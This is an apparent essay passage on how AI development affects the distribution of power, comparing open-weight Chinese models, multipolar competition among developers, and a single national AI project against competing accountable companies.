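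China's open-weight models spread one kind of power more widely, because nobody can cut off their users. But most of the world's compute would still belong to a few companies and states, and Beijing could tell Chinese developers to stop releasing new models.

Exclusive access to the best AI would be less of a danger if no developer or country had a lead. If six developers in four countries had equally good models, none of them could surprise the rest with a much better weapon or cyberattack. They could also expose a rival's plot. The danger would remain inside each country, though, because a dictator doesn't need the best AI in the world to replace his soldiers. A downloaded model that he has trained to obey him might be good enough.

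The distribution of power within the leading country also depends on how that country develops AI. If five American companies competed, published test results and answered to courts, many people would be able to object to their decisions. A single national project, which some advocates of racing want, would put the best models under a few officials and executives, and secrecy would make their decisions hard to challenge. Such a project might give the United States a larger lead over China while leaving most Americans with less control over their government.
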